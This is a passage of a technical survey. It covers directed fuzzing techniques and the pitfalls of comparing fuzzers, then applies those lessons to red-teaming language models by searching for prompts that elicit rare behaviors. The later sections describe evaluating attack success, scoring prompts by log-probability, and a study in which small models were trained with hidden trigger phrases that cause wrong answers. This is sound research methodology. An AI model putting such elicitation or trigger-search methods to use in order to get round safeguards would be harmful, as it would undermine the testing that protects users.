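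The copying happens at line 1480, which execution reaches only if line 1465 finds that the message is a heartbeat request. Böhme and colleagues describe how Katch, the patch-testing tool that they compared with AFLGo, would reach line 1480:

1. Katch looks through the existing test inputs for the one that gets closest to the target. Suppose this is a message that reaches line 1465 but has the wrong type.
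2. It runs this message and writes down the condition for every branch taken, in terms of the input bytes. Joined together, these conditions form the path constraint, c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₙ, where "∧" means "and". Here cₙ is "the type is not heartbeat request".
3. It negates the condition that blocks the way and keeps the earlier ones, which gives c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬cₙ.
4. It gives this formula to a constraint solver called Z3, which computes bytes that satisfy it. The new message has the right type and reaches line 1480.

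The four-byte check would be no harder to solve, because the condition "value = 0xDEADBEEF" already contains the value that satisfies it. The method only works on programs whose conditions the tool can write down exactly and the solver can handle.

AFLGo found Heartbleed in 19 minutes, while Katch failed to find it in a day. Katch had to do more in that experiment than in this example, because none of the starting inputs executed the changed code. Böhme and colleagues ran Katch only once and AFLGo 30 times.

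Heartbleed is also a single bug, and one that favors AFLGo. *KATCH* (2013) reports that Katch executed substantially more of the patched code in 19 GNU programs than the programs' existing tests did. On the benchmark from that paper, Böhme and colleagues found that AFLGo covered only 13% more targets than Katch in the same time. Together, the two tools covered up to 42% more targets than either did alone, so each must have passed conditions that stopped the other.

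Path explosion is one of several things that stop a solver. Thirty if-statements in a row allow 2³⁰ paths, over a billion, and a loop adds another path for every possible number of passes. Katch avoids most of this by starting from a nearby seed, but it chooses that seed greedily, which can lead to a dead end, and it starts over for every target.

Some conditions can't be written down in a form the solver accepts. Katch interprets the program instead of running it directly, and Böhme and colleagues note that its interpreter may not support every instruction, nor its solver floating-point arithmetic. Somebody also has to supply a description of what calls to the operating system or outside libraries do. A tool can write down the condition hash(x) = c for a cryptographic hash function, but such functions are designed so that nobody can feasibly work back from c to x.

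The cheaper methods below mostly do without these formulas. They run the program and observe what happens to the values.

### Copying compared values into the input

To check for 0xDEADBEEF, the program has to hold that number somewhere and compare it with a value from the input. *REDQUEEN* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2019) introduced a fuzzer that reads both values at the moment of comparison.

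The paper's example is a program that requires its input to begin with "MAGICHDR". The fuzzer runs the input "TestSeedInput" once, pausing at each comparison, and finds that the program compares "TestSeed" with "MAGICHDR". It then replaces "TestSeed" in the input with "MAGICHDR", and the result, "MAGICHDRInput", passes. The fuzzer needs no feedback on individual bytes. It can't determine whether the program is testing for equality or for "less than", so it also tries values one higher and one lower.

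This relies on what Aschermann and colleagues call input-to-state correspondence, which means that pieces of the input often turn up in the program's memory almost unchanged. The fuzzer tries a short list of encodings that could account for the difference, such as reversed byte order or a number written out as decimal digits.

The same bytes may also occur in many places. A small disk image consists mostly of zeros, so a comparison involving a single zero byte could come from any of 60,000 positions. RedQueen first replaces as much of the input as it can with random bytes, keeping only changes that don't alter the execution path. It then repeats the comparison on this "colorized" copy, where the compared value is likely to occur only once. This usually takes a few hundred runs per seed.

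Checksums need an extra step. RedQueen looks for comparisons where one side comes straight from the input and the other changes whenever the rest of the input does. It patches the program so that these checks always succeed, fuzzes the code behind them, and then repairs the checksums of any promising input.

In one example, an input has two eight-byte checksums followed by "RQ". Each checksum must equal the sum of all the bytes after it, so the first depends on the second. Starting from "01234567abcdefghRQ", the program computes 967 for the first and 163 for the second. Replacing "abcdefgh" with 163 changes the first sum to 326, so writing in 967 and 163 at once would fail. RedQueen instead writes in 163, runs the program again to get 326, and writes that in too. A final run on the unpatched program confirms that the input works.

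The program computes the correct checksum itself, so the fuzzer can copy it into the file without working backward through the checksum. This would work even for a cryptographic hash, as long as the file contains the hash that the program checks. It fails when the program hashes the input and compares the result with a fixed constant, because the input then has no field to copy the result into.

On LAVA-M, a collection of four programs with artificially inserted bugs, RedQueen found all but two of the 2,265 listed bugs and 335 unlisted ones. This is less impressive than it sounds, because LAVA-M's creators put the bugs behind comparisons with specific values, which RedQueen is good at passing. But RedQueen also found 65 new bugs in real software. Modern fuzzers offer its method as an option called CMPLOG. In *LIBAFLGO*, Geretto, Jemmett and colleagues count CMPLOG among the few academic ideas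 now considered essential, and note that directed fuzzers often lack it.

### Gradient descent on a condition

Copying doesn't work if the program calculates with the input before comparing it. *Angora* (Chen and Chen, 2018) treats each condition as a number, f, to be made smaller. For "a == b", f = |a − b|, and the fuzzer needs f = 0. For "a > b", f = b − a, and the fuzzer needs f < 0. Unlike the yes-or-no result of the if-statement, f shows how close a failed attempt came to meeting the condition.

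One of their examples is the condition i·i − 2·j > 0, where i and j are integers read from the input. Here f = 2j − i², so the condition holds when f is negative. Suppose the seed has i = 3 and j = 10, so f = 11. The fuzzer has no formula for f, so it estimates the slope by running the program again with slightly different inputs. Raising i to 4 gives f = 4, a change of −7. Raising j to 11 gives f = 13, a change of +2. Gradient descent moves each value against its slope, so with a step size of 1 it raises i by 7 and lowers j by 2. With i = 10 and j = 8, f is −84 and the condition holds.

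This takes one extra run per value, so testing every byte of a large file would take too many runs. Angora uses taint tracking, which follows each input byte through the program, to find which bytes affect the condition. In the example, these are bytes 1,024 to 1,031. Tracking is slow, but the fuzzer only does it once per seed and then makes many fast runs without it. Angora also works out which bytes form a single number. If it treated the four bytes of i separately, adding 1 to the highest byte would change i by almost 17 million and give a useless slope.

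Gradient descent needs small changes in the input to cause small, consistent changes in f. It can handle a complicated formula that rises or falls steadily. Chen and Chen give the example of a logarithm approximated by a long polynomial, which a solver would struggle with. A hash gives no useful slope, because changing one bit scrambles the output. Some functions have dips where descent gets stuck, and Angora then restarts from a random point. A test change may also send the run down a different branch before it reaches the condition. Angora then tries a change in the other direction, and if that fails too, it leaves the value unchanged.

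Chen and Chen compared this search with random changes, and with random changes plus a strategy that copies constants into the input. All three started from the same inputs and ran for two hours on each of eight programs. Gradient descent satisfied the most conditions every time, but the margin varied a lot:

| Program | Random changes | Random changes and copied constants | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
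| `file` | 63.5% | 76.0% | 87.1% |
| `xmlwf` | 77.4% | 81.4% | 97.0% |
| `nm` | 57.5% | 66.4% | 80.2% |
| `objdump` | 47.0% | 54.9% | 56.3% |
| `readpng` | 19.9% | 23.7% | 24.5% |

For three quarters of the conditions in `readpng`, none of the three methods succeeded. The test also used an older, cruder copying strategy than RedQueen's, so gradient descent probably adds less to a modern fuzzer than the table shows.

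### Estimating how often a condition holds

Angora improves one input at a time, whereas *MC2* (Shah, She and colleagues, 2022) searches whole regions of inputs. The paper begins with the theoretical question of how many queries the best possible directed fuzzer needs.

A fuzzer needs on the order of N queries, where N is the number of possible inputs, if each query reveals only whether one input reached the target. If each query instead reveals which half of the remaining inputs contains more that reach the target, the fuzzer can discard the other half every time and needs only log₂ N queries. For the four-byte value, this reduces the number of queries from 4.3 billion to 32. Shah and colleagues prove that any fuzzer needs at least on the order of log N queries if each query returns a fixed amount of information.

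Nobody can count the inputs in each half exactly, so MC2 estimates the counts by running a few random inputs from each. If a fraction p of the answers is wrong, throwing away half the inputs each time would soon lose the right one. MC2 therefore keeps every region and gives it a weight. After each answer, it multiplies the weight of the favored side by 1 − p and of the other side by p, then rescales. The expected number of queries grows in proportion to

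log N / (½ − p)².

Raising the error rate of the answers from 1% to 40% thus multiplies the number of queries needed by about 24, but that number still grows only logarithmically with N.

Useful estimates are hard to get because a handful of random inputs will almost never reach the target. MC2 therefore measures each condition on the way separately. It forces every run along a chosen path to the target, even if the input fails some conditions, and records how often each condition would have held. If three conditions hold for 50%, 10% and 0.1% of the inputs, at most 0.1% can satisfy all three, and MC2 uses that upper bound as its estimate.

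For a condition that never held, it uses the same kind of distance as Angora and a form of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far from its mean:

fraction satisfying the condition ≤ variance / (variance + mean²).

If the sampled distances in one half have a mean of 100 and a variance of 400, the bound is 3.8%. If the other half has a mean of 1,000 and the same variance, its bound is 0.04%, so the first half looks more promising.

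These estimates can be badly off. If two conditions each hold for half of the inputs but never for the same ones, MC2 would estimate 50% when the true figure is zero. It also uses five random inputs per estimate and assumes that 1% of its answers are wrong. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the counting has no guaranteed error bounds for arbitrary programs, so their proof of optimality doesn't really cover the fuzzer they built.

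It does work on some hard cases. One bug in LibPNG is a real example of the four-byte check. The program multiplies the image width by the number of color channels, adds 1 and later divides by the result. With three channels and a width of 0x55555555, the result is exactly 2³², which wraps around to 0 in a 32-bit number, and the program crashes when it divides by 0. No other width causes this crash with three channels. Copying the compared value into the input doesn't help because the program compares the result with 0, not the width with 0x55555555. In Shah and colleagues' simplified version of the code, gradient descent from a small width would reduce the width to 0, where the result is 1, and get stuck.

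MC2 triggered this bug in 3 minutes 17 seconds on average, while AFLGo failed in all 20 of its six-hour runs. The formula above may explain why sampling helps. In a region around the right width, some results are just below 2³² and others have wrapped around to nearly 0. The resulting large variance makes the region look promising.

On Magma, a benchmark of real bugs in widely used libraries, MC2 found 28 bugs within six hours and AFLGo found 12. Shah and colleagues report an average speedup of 134 times, but a single bug accounts for more than two fifths of that average, and the median is 38. MC2 relies on nearby inputs behaving alike, so that it can learn something about a region of inputs from a few samples. The program must also produce meaningful values when MC2 forces it down branches the input would not have taken.

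### Stopping runs that cannot reach the target

Directed fuzzers spend much of their time on runs that can't reach the target. Huang, Guo and colleagues found in *BEACON* that more than 95% of AFLGo's inputs never reached the target in 24-hour tests on four known vulnerabilities. Their fuzzer, Beacon, works out before fuzzing which runs can't succeed and stops them early.

In the Beacon paper's example, a run reaches the target only if a variable w is greater than 10 at line 18. Before that, the program replaces w with either w − 15 or 15 − w, depending on another condition. Working backward from line 18 shows that w must have started above 25 or below 5. Beacon inserts a check right after the program first sets w, which ends any run where w is from 5 to 25. It also ends runs that enter code with no route to the target.

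The analysis has to be fast, so Beacon mostly tracks simple ranges for each variable. Merging "below 5" and "above 25" into a single range would allow every value and make the check pointless, but keeping every range separate would bring back path explosion. Beacon therefore keeps a limited number of ranges and merges those with the smallest gap between them when it has to. Merging only loosens the conditions, so Beacon never stops a run that could have reached the target. Beacon cut short about 83% of the execution paths in Huang and colleagues' tests.

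Srivastava, Nagy and colleagues (2022), in *One Fuzz Doesn’t Fit All*, use a simpler rule. Their fuzzer, SieveFuzz, ignores the values of variables and ends a run when it enters a function that cannot lead to the target. One of their targets is in the part of a language interpreter that reads a program's text, so everything the interpreter does afterward, including running the program, is irrelevant. SieveFuzz can exclude little code when most of the code it tests can lead to the target.

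Indirect calls are a problem here, as they were for AFLGo's distances. SieveFuzz adds them to its map as it observes them during fuzzing, which avoids listing many calls that could never happen. But the map may be missing routes through calls that SieveFuzz hasn't yet observed, so it doesn't have Beacon's guarantee.

Both fuzzers rely on programs having points after which a run can no longer reach the target, and on an analysis being able to identify those points in advance. Stopping runs there saves time on failures but doesn't make any given try more likely to succeed. The fuzzer would still need 4.3 billion guesses to pass the four-byte check, and the checks inserted to stop runs early add some time to every run.

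### Intermediate conditions written by a language model

Beacon derives its conditions mechanically from the code, which limits it to simple facts about variables. Some requirements are obvious only to a person who understands what the program is for. *Locus* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model agent to write conditions for these requirements.

The main example is another LibPNG bug, in which an oversized color palette overflows a buffer. A PNG file is a series of labeled chunks, and the palette is in an optional chunk called PLTE. The program reads the chunks in a loop, with a separate branch for each type. In the control-flow graph, all of these branches are equally far from the target, so a fuzzer guided only by distance doesn't favor files with a palette.

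The agent searched the code and first proposed stopping any run without a PLTE (palette) chunk just before the call to the vulnerable function. This check was correct but nearly useless because the program already had a similar one there. The agent then moved the check to the end of the reading loop, and finally into the branch that handles image data. The PNG standard requires the palette to come before the image data, so any run that reaches this branch without a palette can be stopped there. With this three-line change, AFLGo triggered the bug eight times as fast.

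A wrong condition could stop the runs the fuzzer is looking for, and fuzzed files often break the rules of their format. Locus therefore uses symbolic execution to look for a path that violates the condition and still triggers the bug. If it finds one, the agent has to revise the condition. This check is easier than using symbolic execution to find an input that crashes the program, because it only has to compare one proposed condition with the target.

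The added conditions also provide feedback, because each is a new branch in the program. An input that satisfies one increases coverage and enters the seed pool. Satisfying "the file has a palette" becomes a step toward the crash, much like getting one byte right in the four-byte example.

Zhu and colleagues added Locus's conditions to programs from the Magma benchmark and ran eight existing fuzzers on them. The average speedup was 41.6 times, with about 70 for the directed fuzzers and 13 for the others. As with Staczzer's predicted call stacks, some of the speedup may come from memorization, since the bugs are public and the palette bug dates from 2013. But Locus also found eight bugs that nobody had yet fixed. It works when every run that triggers the bug must pass through a recognizable intermediate state and the agent can express that state as a condition on the program's variables at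 a particular line.

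## Do directed fuzzers beat good undirected ones?

Most papers on directed fuzzing measure their speedups against AFLGo or a fuzzer derived from it. Neither AFLGo nor AFL has had a significant update in years, while newer undirected fuzzers have improved a great deal. A directed fuzzer can therefore be several times as fast as AFLGo and still be slower than a publicly available undirected one.

Geretto and colleagues tested whether this happens. They rebuilt three directed fuzzers on LibAFL, a modern library of fuzzing components, so that each differs from plain LibAFL mainly in how it directs the search toward a target. LibAFLGo uses AFLGo's distances and schedule, and LibHawkeye uses Hawkeye's distances. LibDAFL follows DAFL, a 2023 fuzzer that measures distance along the flow of data. They also ran Beacon in its original form.

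### The LibAFLGo experiment

The bugs came from Magma, the benchmark of real bugs on which MC2 and Locus did well. *The Impact of Magma* (2026) counts 138 bugs in version 1.2 and 127 in the 2025 version. Each bug has its own check in the code that records when an input triggers it. Geretto and colleagues tested 40 bug-harness pairs, where a harness is the small program that passes inputs to the code under test. They ran each fuzzer 16 times on each pair, for 24 hours per run. They included the time to build the program, because most directed fuzzers must reanalyze and recompile it for every new target.

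LibAFLGo was significantly faster than undirected LibAFL in one case and significantly slower in six. About half of the six slowdowns hardly matter. On one LibPNG bug, for example, the median time was 30 seconds with LibAFLGo and 27 with LibAFL, and the difference was build time. But on a bug in the audio library libsndfile, LibAFLGo took 2.5 hours instead of 25 minutes, and on one in OpenSSL it took 8.5 hours instead of 5.3. Geretto and colleagues think that AFLGo's distances misdirected the fuzzer there.

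The newer directed fuzzers did worse overall, although they had some striking successes. The table shows median times, including the build, for six bugs, most of which are exceptions where directed fuzzing did better. If fewer than half the runs succeeded, there is no median, so the table shows the share of runs that succeeded.

| Bug (project) | LibAFL | LibAFLGo | LibHawkeye | LibDAFL | Beacon |
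|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL002 (SQLite) | 3 min | 3.5 min | 2.2 h | 38% of runs | never |
| PNG007 (LibPNG) | 12 min | 15 min | 25% of runs | never | 11 h |
| SND006 (libsndfile) | 25 min | 2.5 h | 2.3 min | 38% of runs | never |
| SSL020 (OpenSSL) | 9.9 h | 2.1 h | 5 h | 7.4 h | did not build |
| PDF018 (Poppler) | 20 h | 21 h | 14 h | 14 min | never |
| PDF021 (Poppler) | 12% of runs | 6% of runs | 44% of runs | never | never |

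LibDAFL's 14 minutes on PDF018 were almost entirely build time. The fuzzing itself took 20 seconds, compared with 20 hours for LibAFL. But LibDAFL never found five other bugs that LibAFL found in every run, typically within 20 minutes. LibDAFL would be a poor choice for a tester who doesn't know in advance what kind of bug the program contains.

LibHawkeye's result on PDF021 more likely comes from its analysis of indirect calls, which LibAFLGo ignores. Poppler, the PDF library containing this bug, is written in C++ and probably has many such calls. Building with this analysis took 61 minutes on Poppler and about two hours on SQLite, where LibAFL found the SQL002 bug in three minutes. The analysis is worth the build time only for small programs, which are quick to analyze, or for bugs that take an undirected fuzzer many hours to find.

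Beacon's analysis was slower still. It took 11 hours to build the Poppler targets. The OpenSSL targets that it could build took 35 to 40 hours, longer than the time limit for a run. Even excluding build times, Beacon was faster than LibAFL on one bug and significantly slower on four, although it ran without the memory-error checks that slowed the other fuzzers.

### Why the older speedups disappear

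Part of the reason is how the fuzzers start each run. AFLGo and its descendants make a fresh copy of the running program for every input. LibAFL calls the tested code in a loop inside one process, and the harness cleans up after each call. The loop is much faster, but it requires every run to finish normally. Beacon stops runs partway, so it has to use the slower method, and the time it saves on runs that can't reach the bug doesn't make up for that. Geretto and colleagues also suspect that Beacon sometimes cuts off code that a run needs to reach the bug, which its design is supposed to prevent.

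The slowdown from extra work also looks smaller on a slow fuzzer. If tracking distances adds 0.1 milliseconds to each run, a fuzzer that takes 1 millisecond per run becomes about 9% slower, while one that takes 0.1 milliseconds loses half its speed.

Modern undirected fuzzers have also solved some of the problems that directed ones were built to solve. CMPLOG, the option based on RedQueen, gets LibAFL past many narrow conditions, whether or not they lead to a target. MOPT, another standard option, learns which kinds of mutation tend to produce useful inputs. A directed fuzzer that adds its own method for getting past the same conditions has the overhead of both methods and may gain little from the second.

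The experiment has a bias in LibAFL's favor. Geretto and colleagues picked the 40 pairs by running LibAFL ten times for seven days each and keeping the bugs it reached at least once. They argue that aiming only changes the order in which a fuzzer explores, so LibAFL would eventually reach anything a directed fuzzer can. But this procedure would have excluded any bug that a directed fuzzer could find in a day but that takes LibAFL a month. The rebuilt fuzzers are also approximations. LibDAFL in particular uses a different data-flow analysis from the original. Geretto and colleagues could not include MC2 because its forced branches don't work with LibAFL's fast loop.

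Separate evidence points the same way, though. Zhu and colleagues, who built Locus, list results for 28 Magma bugs with a 24-hour limit. When the fuzzers ran without Locus's conditions, the undirected AFL++ found all 28 bugs and the older AFL, also undirected, found 19. Among the directed fuzzers, AFLGo found 15 and Beacon found 13, while the newer SelectFuzz found 20 and Titan found 18.

Their results also suggest that knowledge of the target is more useful when added to a good undirected fuzzer. Locus's conditions made AFL++ 15.3 times as fast on average, but most of that average comes from one bug that it found 290 times as fast, and the median speedup was 2.1. Preparing the conditions took between 8 and 23 minutes, depending on the project. Even with that time included, AFL++ was still faster with the conditions than without them on 18 of the 28 bugs. But new work still compares directed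 fuzzers mainly with each other. *AFLGopher* (2025), which predicts how feasible each branch is, summarizes its results as an advantage over "contemporary directed fuzzers".

### Five pitfalls in comparing fuzzers

Even a comparison between two directed fuzzers can easily go wrong. In *Evaluating Directed Fuzzers*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 14 papers and ran five directed fuzzers on 12 known bugs, 160 times each, using about 30 years of processor time. They found five pitfalls, several of which were enough to change which fuzzer performed best.

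The first problem is vague targets. Of the 12 papers that used bugs from CVE, a public catalog of vulnerabilities, six identified them only by CVE number. CVE-2016-4492, for example, covers two crashes a few lines apart in the same function. With the first line as the target, the fuzzer Beacon was fastest, with a median of 333 seconds, and WindRanger took 2,460. With the second, DAFL was fastest, at 149 seconds, and WindRanger took 339.

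After a crash, the tester has to decide whether the right bug caused it, a step called crash triage. A common test is to run the crashing input on a version of the program with the bug fixed. If the input no longer crashes the program, it must have triggered that bug. For CVE-2016-4491, the first fix was incomplete. Judged by that fix, DAFL succeeded in 63 of 160 runs and AFLGo in 16. With the complete fix, DAFL's count rose to 71 and AFLGo's to 158, though the fuzzers themselves had not changed. Only five of the 14 papers described their triage in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.

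Counting analysis time can also change a result. On another bug, AFLGo and Beacon took about the same time to fuzz, 226 and 248 seconds, but Beacon's analysis beforehand took 77 minutes and AFLGo's took less than four.

The papers repeated each experiment 16 times on average, and half of the papers used ten or fewer repetitions. Kim and colleagues took 160 runs on an easy bug that every fuzzer always found, and split them into groups of ten or 20. The ranking of AFLGo, Beacon and SelectFuzz changed drastically from group to group. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend more than 20 runs, while Geretto and colleagues used 16.

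The last pitfall is that most of the usual statistical tools assume the time to find the bug is known for every run. When a run reaches the time limit without finding the bug, the tester knows only that finding it would have taken longer than the limit. Statisticians call such an observation censored.

### Why timeouts need survival analysis

Suppose two fuzzers each get ten runs of up to 24 hours. Fuzzer A finds the bug in four runs, after 1, 1, 2 and 2 hours, and times out in the other six. Fuzzer B finds it in all ten, after 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 7 hours.

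| Treatment of the timeouts | A | B | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them and take the mean | 1.5 h | 5 h | A |
| Count each as 24 h and take the mean | 15 h | 5 h | B |
| The same, if the limit had been 7 h | 4.8 h | 5 h | A |
| Median from survival analysis | over 24 h | 5 h | B |

Dropping the runs that timed out makes A look faster than it is, because only its successful runs count. Counting those runs as if they had finished at the time limit is better, but the result then depends on the limit. Böhme et al. (AFLGo), Chen et al. (Hawkeye) and Shah et al. (MC2) all calculated averages this way, so the exact speedups they report depend partly on the time limits they chose.

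Survival analysis comes from medical research, where a trial often ends before every patient has had the event under study. Its basic tool, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, gives the probability S(t) that a run has still not found the bug at time t:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) · (1 − d₂/n₂) · …

The estimate has one factor for each time, up to t, at which some run found the bug. In each factor, d is the number of runs that found it at that time, and n is the number still going just before. For A, the estimate falls to 1 − 2/10 = 0.8 after one hour and to 0.8 × (1 − 2/8) = 0.6 after two, then stays there. It never drops to 0.5, so we know only that A's median exceeds 24 hours. For B, the estimate falls below 0.5 at five hours.

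When every run has the same time limit, this is the share of runs that haven't succeeded. The formula matters more when runs stop at different times. If one of A's failed runs had ended after 90 minutes because a machine broke down, it would count in the first factor but not the second, which would become 1 − 2/7.

The log-rank test uses the same counts to compare two fuzzers. Each time a run finds the bug, the test computes the probability that the run was one of A's if the fuzzers were equally good. In the example, these probabilities add up to about 7.2 expected successes for A, which had four. The p-value is about 0.07, so ten runs of each fuzzer would not show a significant difference at the usual threshold of 0.05.

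Kim and colleagues found a real case where the choice of statistical test changes the conclusion. On CVE-2017-9988, DAFL had a median time of 703 seconds and AFLGo 1,066, but DAFL timed out 17 times in 160 runs and AFLGo only once. When they counted each timeout as 24 hours, the Mann–Whitney U test, which is standard in fuzzing papers, favored DAFL (p = 0.014). The log-rank test found no significant difference (p > 0.5).

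They also recommend plotting all the times, because a single number can leave out information a tester would want. Fuzzer A is unreliable, but when it succeeds, it does so quickly. A tester who restarted it every two hours would have a 64% chance of finding the bug within four hours, compared with 40% for B.

### Choosing the target

All of these experiments gave the fuzzers the location of a real bug. That is fair for reproducing a known crash, but a tester looking for new bugs has to guess where they are. In *SoK: Where to Fuzz?*, Weissberg, Möller and colleagues (2024) compared methods of guessing, but did not run a directed fuzzer. They reproduced 1,621 crashes in 97 projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. They had each method rank all the functions in a project, then checked how high it ranked the functions that were active when the program crashed.

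Simple measures of the code did best. The top method, Leopard-V, adds up features such as pointer arithmetic, nested control structures and the number of parameters. The function it ranked first was active at the crash in 13% of cases. Ranking by recent changes, counting the places where a memory checker had inserted tests, and using a language model trained to spot vulnerable code all did worse than these measures but better than chance when the methods could name at least 25 functions. When they could name only a few, ranking by recent changes did considerably worse than the other two. Another model, LineVul, did no better than random ranking.

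The language-model results are weak evidence about current systems, since the better model had only 220 million parameters. A function can also be active at a crash without causing it. Still, a fuzzer directed at Leopard-V's top-ranked function would usually have the wrong target. An undirected fuzzer doesn't need a predicted target, and as Geretto and colleagues point out, it can test for many targets at once without slowing down or rebuilding the program.

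### Rules for comparing prompt searches

The same mistakes are easy to make when comparing ways of searching for prompts. A behavior's name, like a CVE number, leaves unclear what counts as finding it. For example, if the behavior is falsely claiming that veins look blue because of deoxygenated blood, one judge might accept a response that mentions this as a common belief and then corrects it, while another might reject it. The tester should therefore publish the judge and the full rubric, including the judge's instructions and the cutoff for a yes.

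*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviews 76 papers on red teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it misbehave, and compares eight evaluators on identical responses. Changing the evaluator or its cutoff changed the success rate, and in one comparison it changed which model looked more robust. Using the same judge for every search method is not enough, because the judge's error rates can differ between methods as well as between models (*Comparison requires valid measurement*, 2026). The tester should therefore check a sample of verdicts for each method separately.

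The compute used to train the searcher corresponds to a fuzzer's analysis time. Li and colleagues' investigator model, for example, needs training before it can write useful prompts. Suppose training uses a million responses from the tested model, after which each behavior takes 500 responses to find instead of 10,500. Training then breaks even after 100 behaviors, but finding only one would take 1,000,500 responses instead of 10,500. Retraining the searcher for a new version of the tested model restarts the count.

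The tester has to repeat the whole search, with new random choices each time. If the method includes training, the tester should repeat that too, because one lucky training run can make every later search look good. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) repeats the warning that small evaluations produce wide confidence intervals and unreliable comparisons. For example, two successes in ten searches are compatible with true success rates from about 3% to 56%.

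A search that runs out of budget is a censored observation, like a fuzzing run that times out. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) applies survival analysis to the number of responses a model generates before the first unsafe one. Its method requires the budget for each prompt to be independent of how the responses turn out, and the Kaplan–Meier estimator requires a similar condition. A tester who abandons searches that look hopeless and reports them as censored will make the search method seem better than it is.

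Single responses can be censored too, because when a response reaches the token limit, its recorded length is only a minimum. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) keeps these responses in the data as unfinished instead of discarding them. In a search for runaway output, they are the responses the tester is looking for.

Finally, every comparison should include plain sampling, in which the tester gives the model ordinary prompts and judges many responses. If each response has the same independent chance p of showing the behavior, the chance of seeing it at least once in n responses is

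1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each response has a p = 1/1,000 chance of showing the behavior, repeated sampling has a better than even chance of finding it within 693 responses, so a search method that typically needs 1,000 is worse than plain sampling. The sampling baseline should get equally efficient software and the same total budget as the other method, including whatever that method spent on training. Like an undirected fuzzer, sampling can also look for many targets at once, because the tester can check each response against every rubric.

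## What can measure how close a prompt is to a rare behavior?

Sampling a model's responses shows how often a prompt produces the rare behavior, but it can't rank prompts that haven't produced it in any sample. A search needs such a ranking to decide which prompts to change further, just as AFLGo uses distance to rank inputs that have all missed the target.

The natural measure is the chance that a prompt produces the target behavior, which *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, et al., 2025) calls its elicitation probability. A tester can estimate it from responses alone, but this takes too many responses when the behavior is rare. Suppose the chance is 1 in 10,000 for one prompt and 1 in a million for another. If the tester samples 1,000 responses to each, there is about a 90% chance that the first prompt never produces the behavior and a 99.9% chance that the second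 never does. The tester usually couldn't tell the two prompts apart, although the first is 100 times as likely to produce the behavior in any one response.

### The log-probability of one string

If the target is a fixed string, a tester can run the model once on the prompt followed by the string to get the probability of every token in the string, without waiting for the model to write it. Anyone can compute these probabilities for a model with downloadable weights, but a service that returns only text doesn't provide them.

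The product of many probabilities is tiny, so searches usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the target is the wrong answer "It is Sydney, Australia". Counting the comma, that is five tokens:

| Token | It | is | Sydney | , | Australia |
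|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Natural logarithm | −0.11 | −0.22 | −6.91 | −0.11 | −0.11 |

The probabilities multiply to about 5.8 × 10⁻⁴, and their logarithms add up to −7.45. "Sydney" contributes 93% of that sum. If the other four tokens became certain, the string's probability would rise only to 0.001. If the probability of "Sydney" rose to 0.9 and the others stayed the same, the string's probability would rise to 0.52.

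The third token is like an unmet branch in a program. The two tokens after it get high probabilities only because the calculation puts "Sydney" in place first, even though the model would hardly ever write that word. MC2 also measures the conditions that come after a failed one, but it gets only an upper bound, while multiplying the token probabilities gives the exact probability.

This measure gives partial credit. A prompt that raises the probability of "Sydney" from 0.001 to 0.01 improves the log-probability by 2.3, even if nearly every response still names Canberra. But this helps a search only if the probability rises gradually as the prompt gets closer to one that works, and in some models it doesn't. For *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the small model Gemma 2 2B to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained a specific trigger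 phrase. Without the phrase, the models hardly ever did this. The researchers ran a search that changed prompts one token at a time to make wrong answers more probable. When the trigger was "flower", the search recovered it in 5.1% of cases. It never recovered "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower".

Graham and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any signal until the whole phrase is present, which is the same problem as in the four-byte check. With a vocabulary the size of Llama 3's, finding two tokens one at a time takes at most 256,512 tries, while finding both at once can take 16.4 billion.

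The score can also rise for the wrong reason. In another of Graham and colleagues' tasks, a story about a politician's healthcare plan ended with economists judging the plan, and the search had to rewrite an earlier sentence so that the model would predict "rash" instead of "sound". The search added mentions of shingles and a fever, which made "rash" more likely, but in the sense of a skin condition.

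The sum also doesn't show which tokens make the target string unlikely. Five tokens with a probability of 0.226 each give the same total as the table above. If 0.226 is the highest probability at every step, greedy decoding writes the whole target string, but in the table's case it never gets past the second token. The log-probability measures how likely the target string is under random sampling, so a tester who uses greedy decoding needs to check how far each target token's probability is below that of the most probable token.

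When a behavior can be worded in many ways, the probability of one string is also a poor measure of how likely the behavior is. Suppose prompt A makes the model give a false answer in 2% of responses, spread evenly over 200 wordings, so each wording has a probability of 0.01%. Prompt B makes the model give the false answer in 0.1% of responses, always in the same one of those wordings. A search for that wording would rank B ten times as high as A, although A is 20 times as likely to produce the behavior. Li and colleagues reduce this problem for their rubrics by having one model propose responses that the judge would accept and another look for prompts that lead to those responses. The search then covers several wordings, but each prompt's score still depends on only one of them.

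### A lower bound on the whole behavior

To score every wording at once, the tester would have to add up the probabilities of all acceptable responses:

P = Σ p(y | x), over all y with J(y) = 1.

That list is far too long to go through, but a helper can propose entries from it. The helper is a second distribution, q, that shows the behavior readily, such as a copy of the model that somebody has trained to do so. Assume for now that it produces only acceptable responses. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) turns the sum into an average over the helper's responses:

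P ≥ Σ q(y) · p(y | x)/q(y) = E_q[p(y | x)/q(y)].

The two sides are equal if the helper can produce every acceptable response. Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

log P ≥ E_q[log p(y | x) − log q(y)].

The tester draws responses from the helper, computes the log-probability of each under both the helper and the tested model, and averages the differences. The tested model does not have to produce the behavior itself.

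Averaging the logarithms of the ratios gives a usable figure from a few draws because the logarithms stay within a manageable range. Averaging the ratios directly would avoid the loss from Jensen's inequality, but for long responses the ratios can differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, and nearly all of the average may come from responses that the helper almost never draws.

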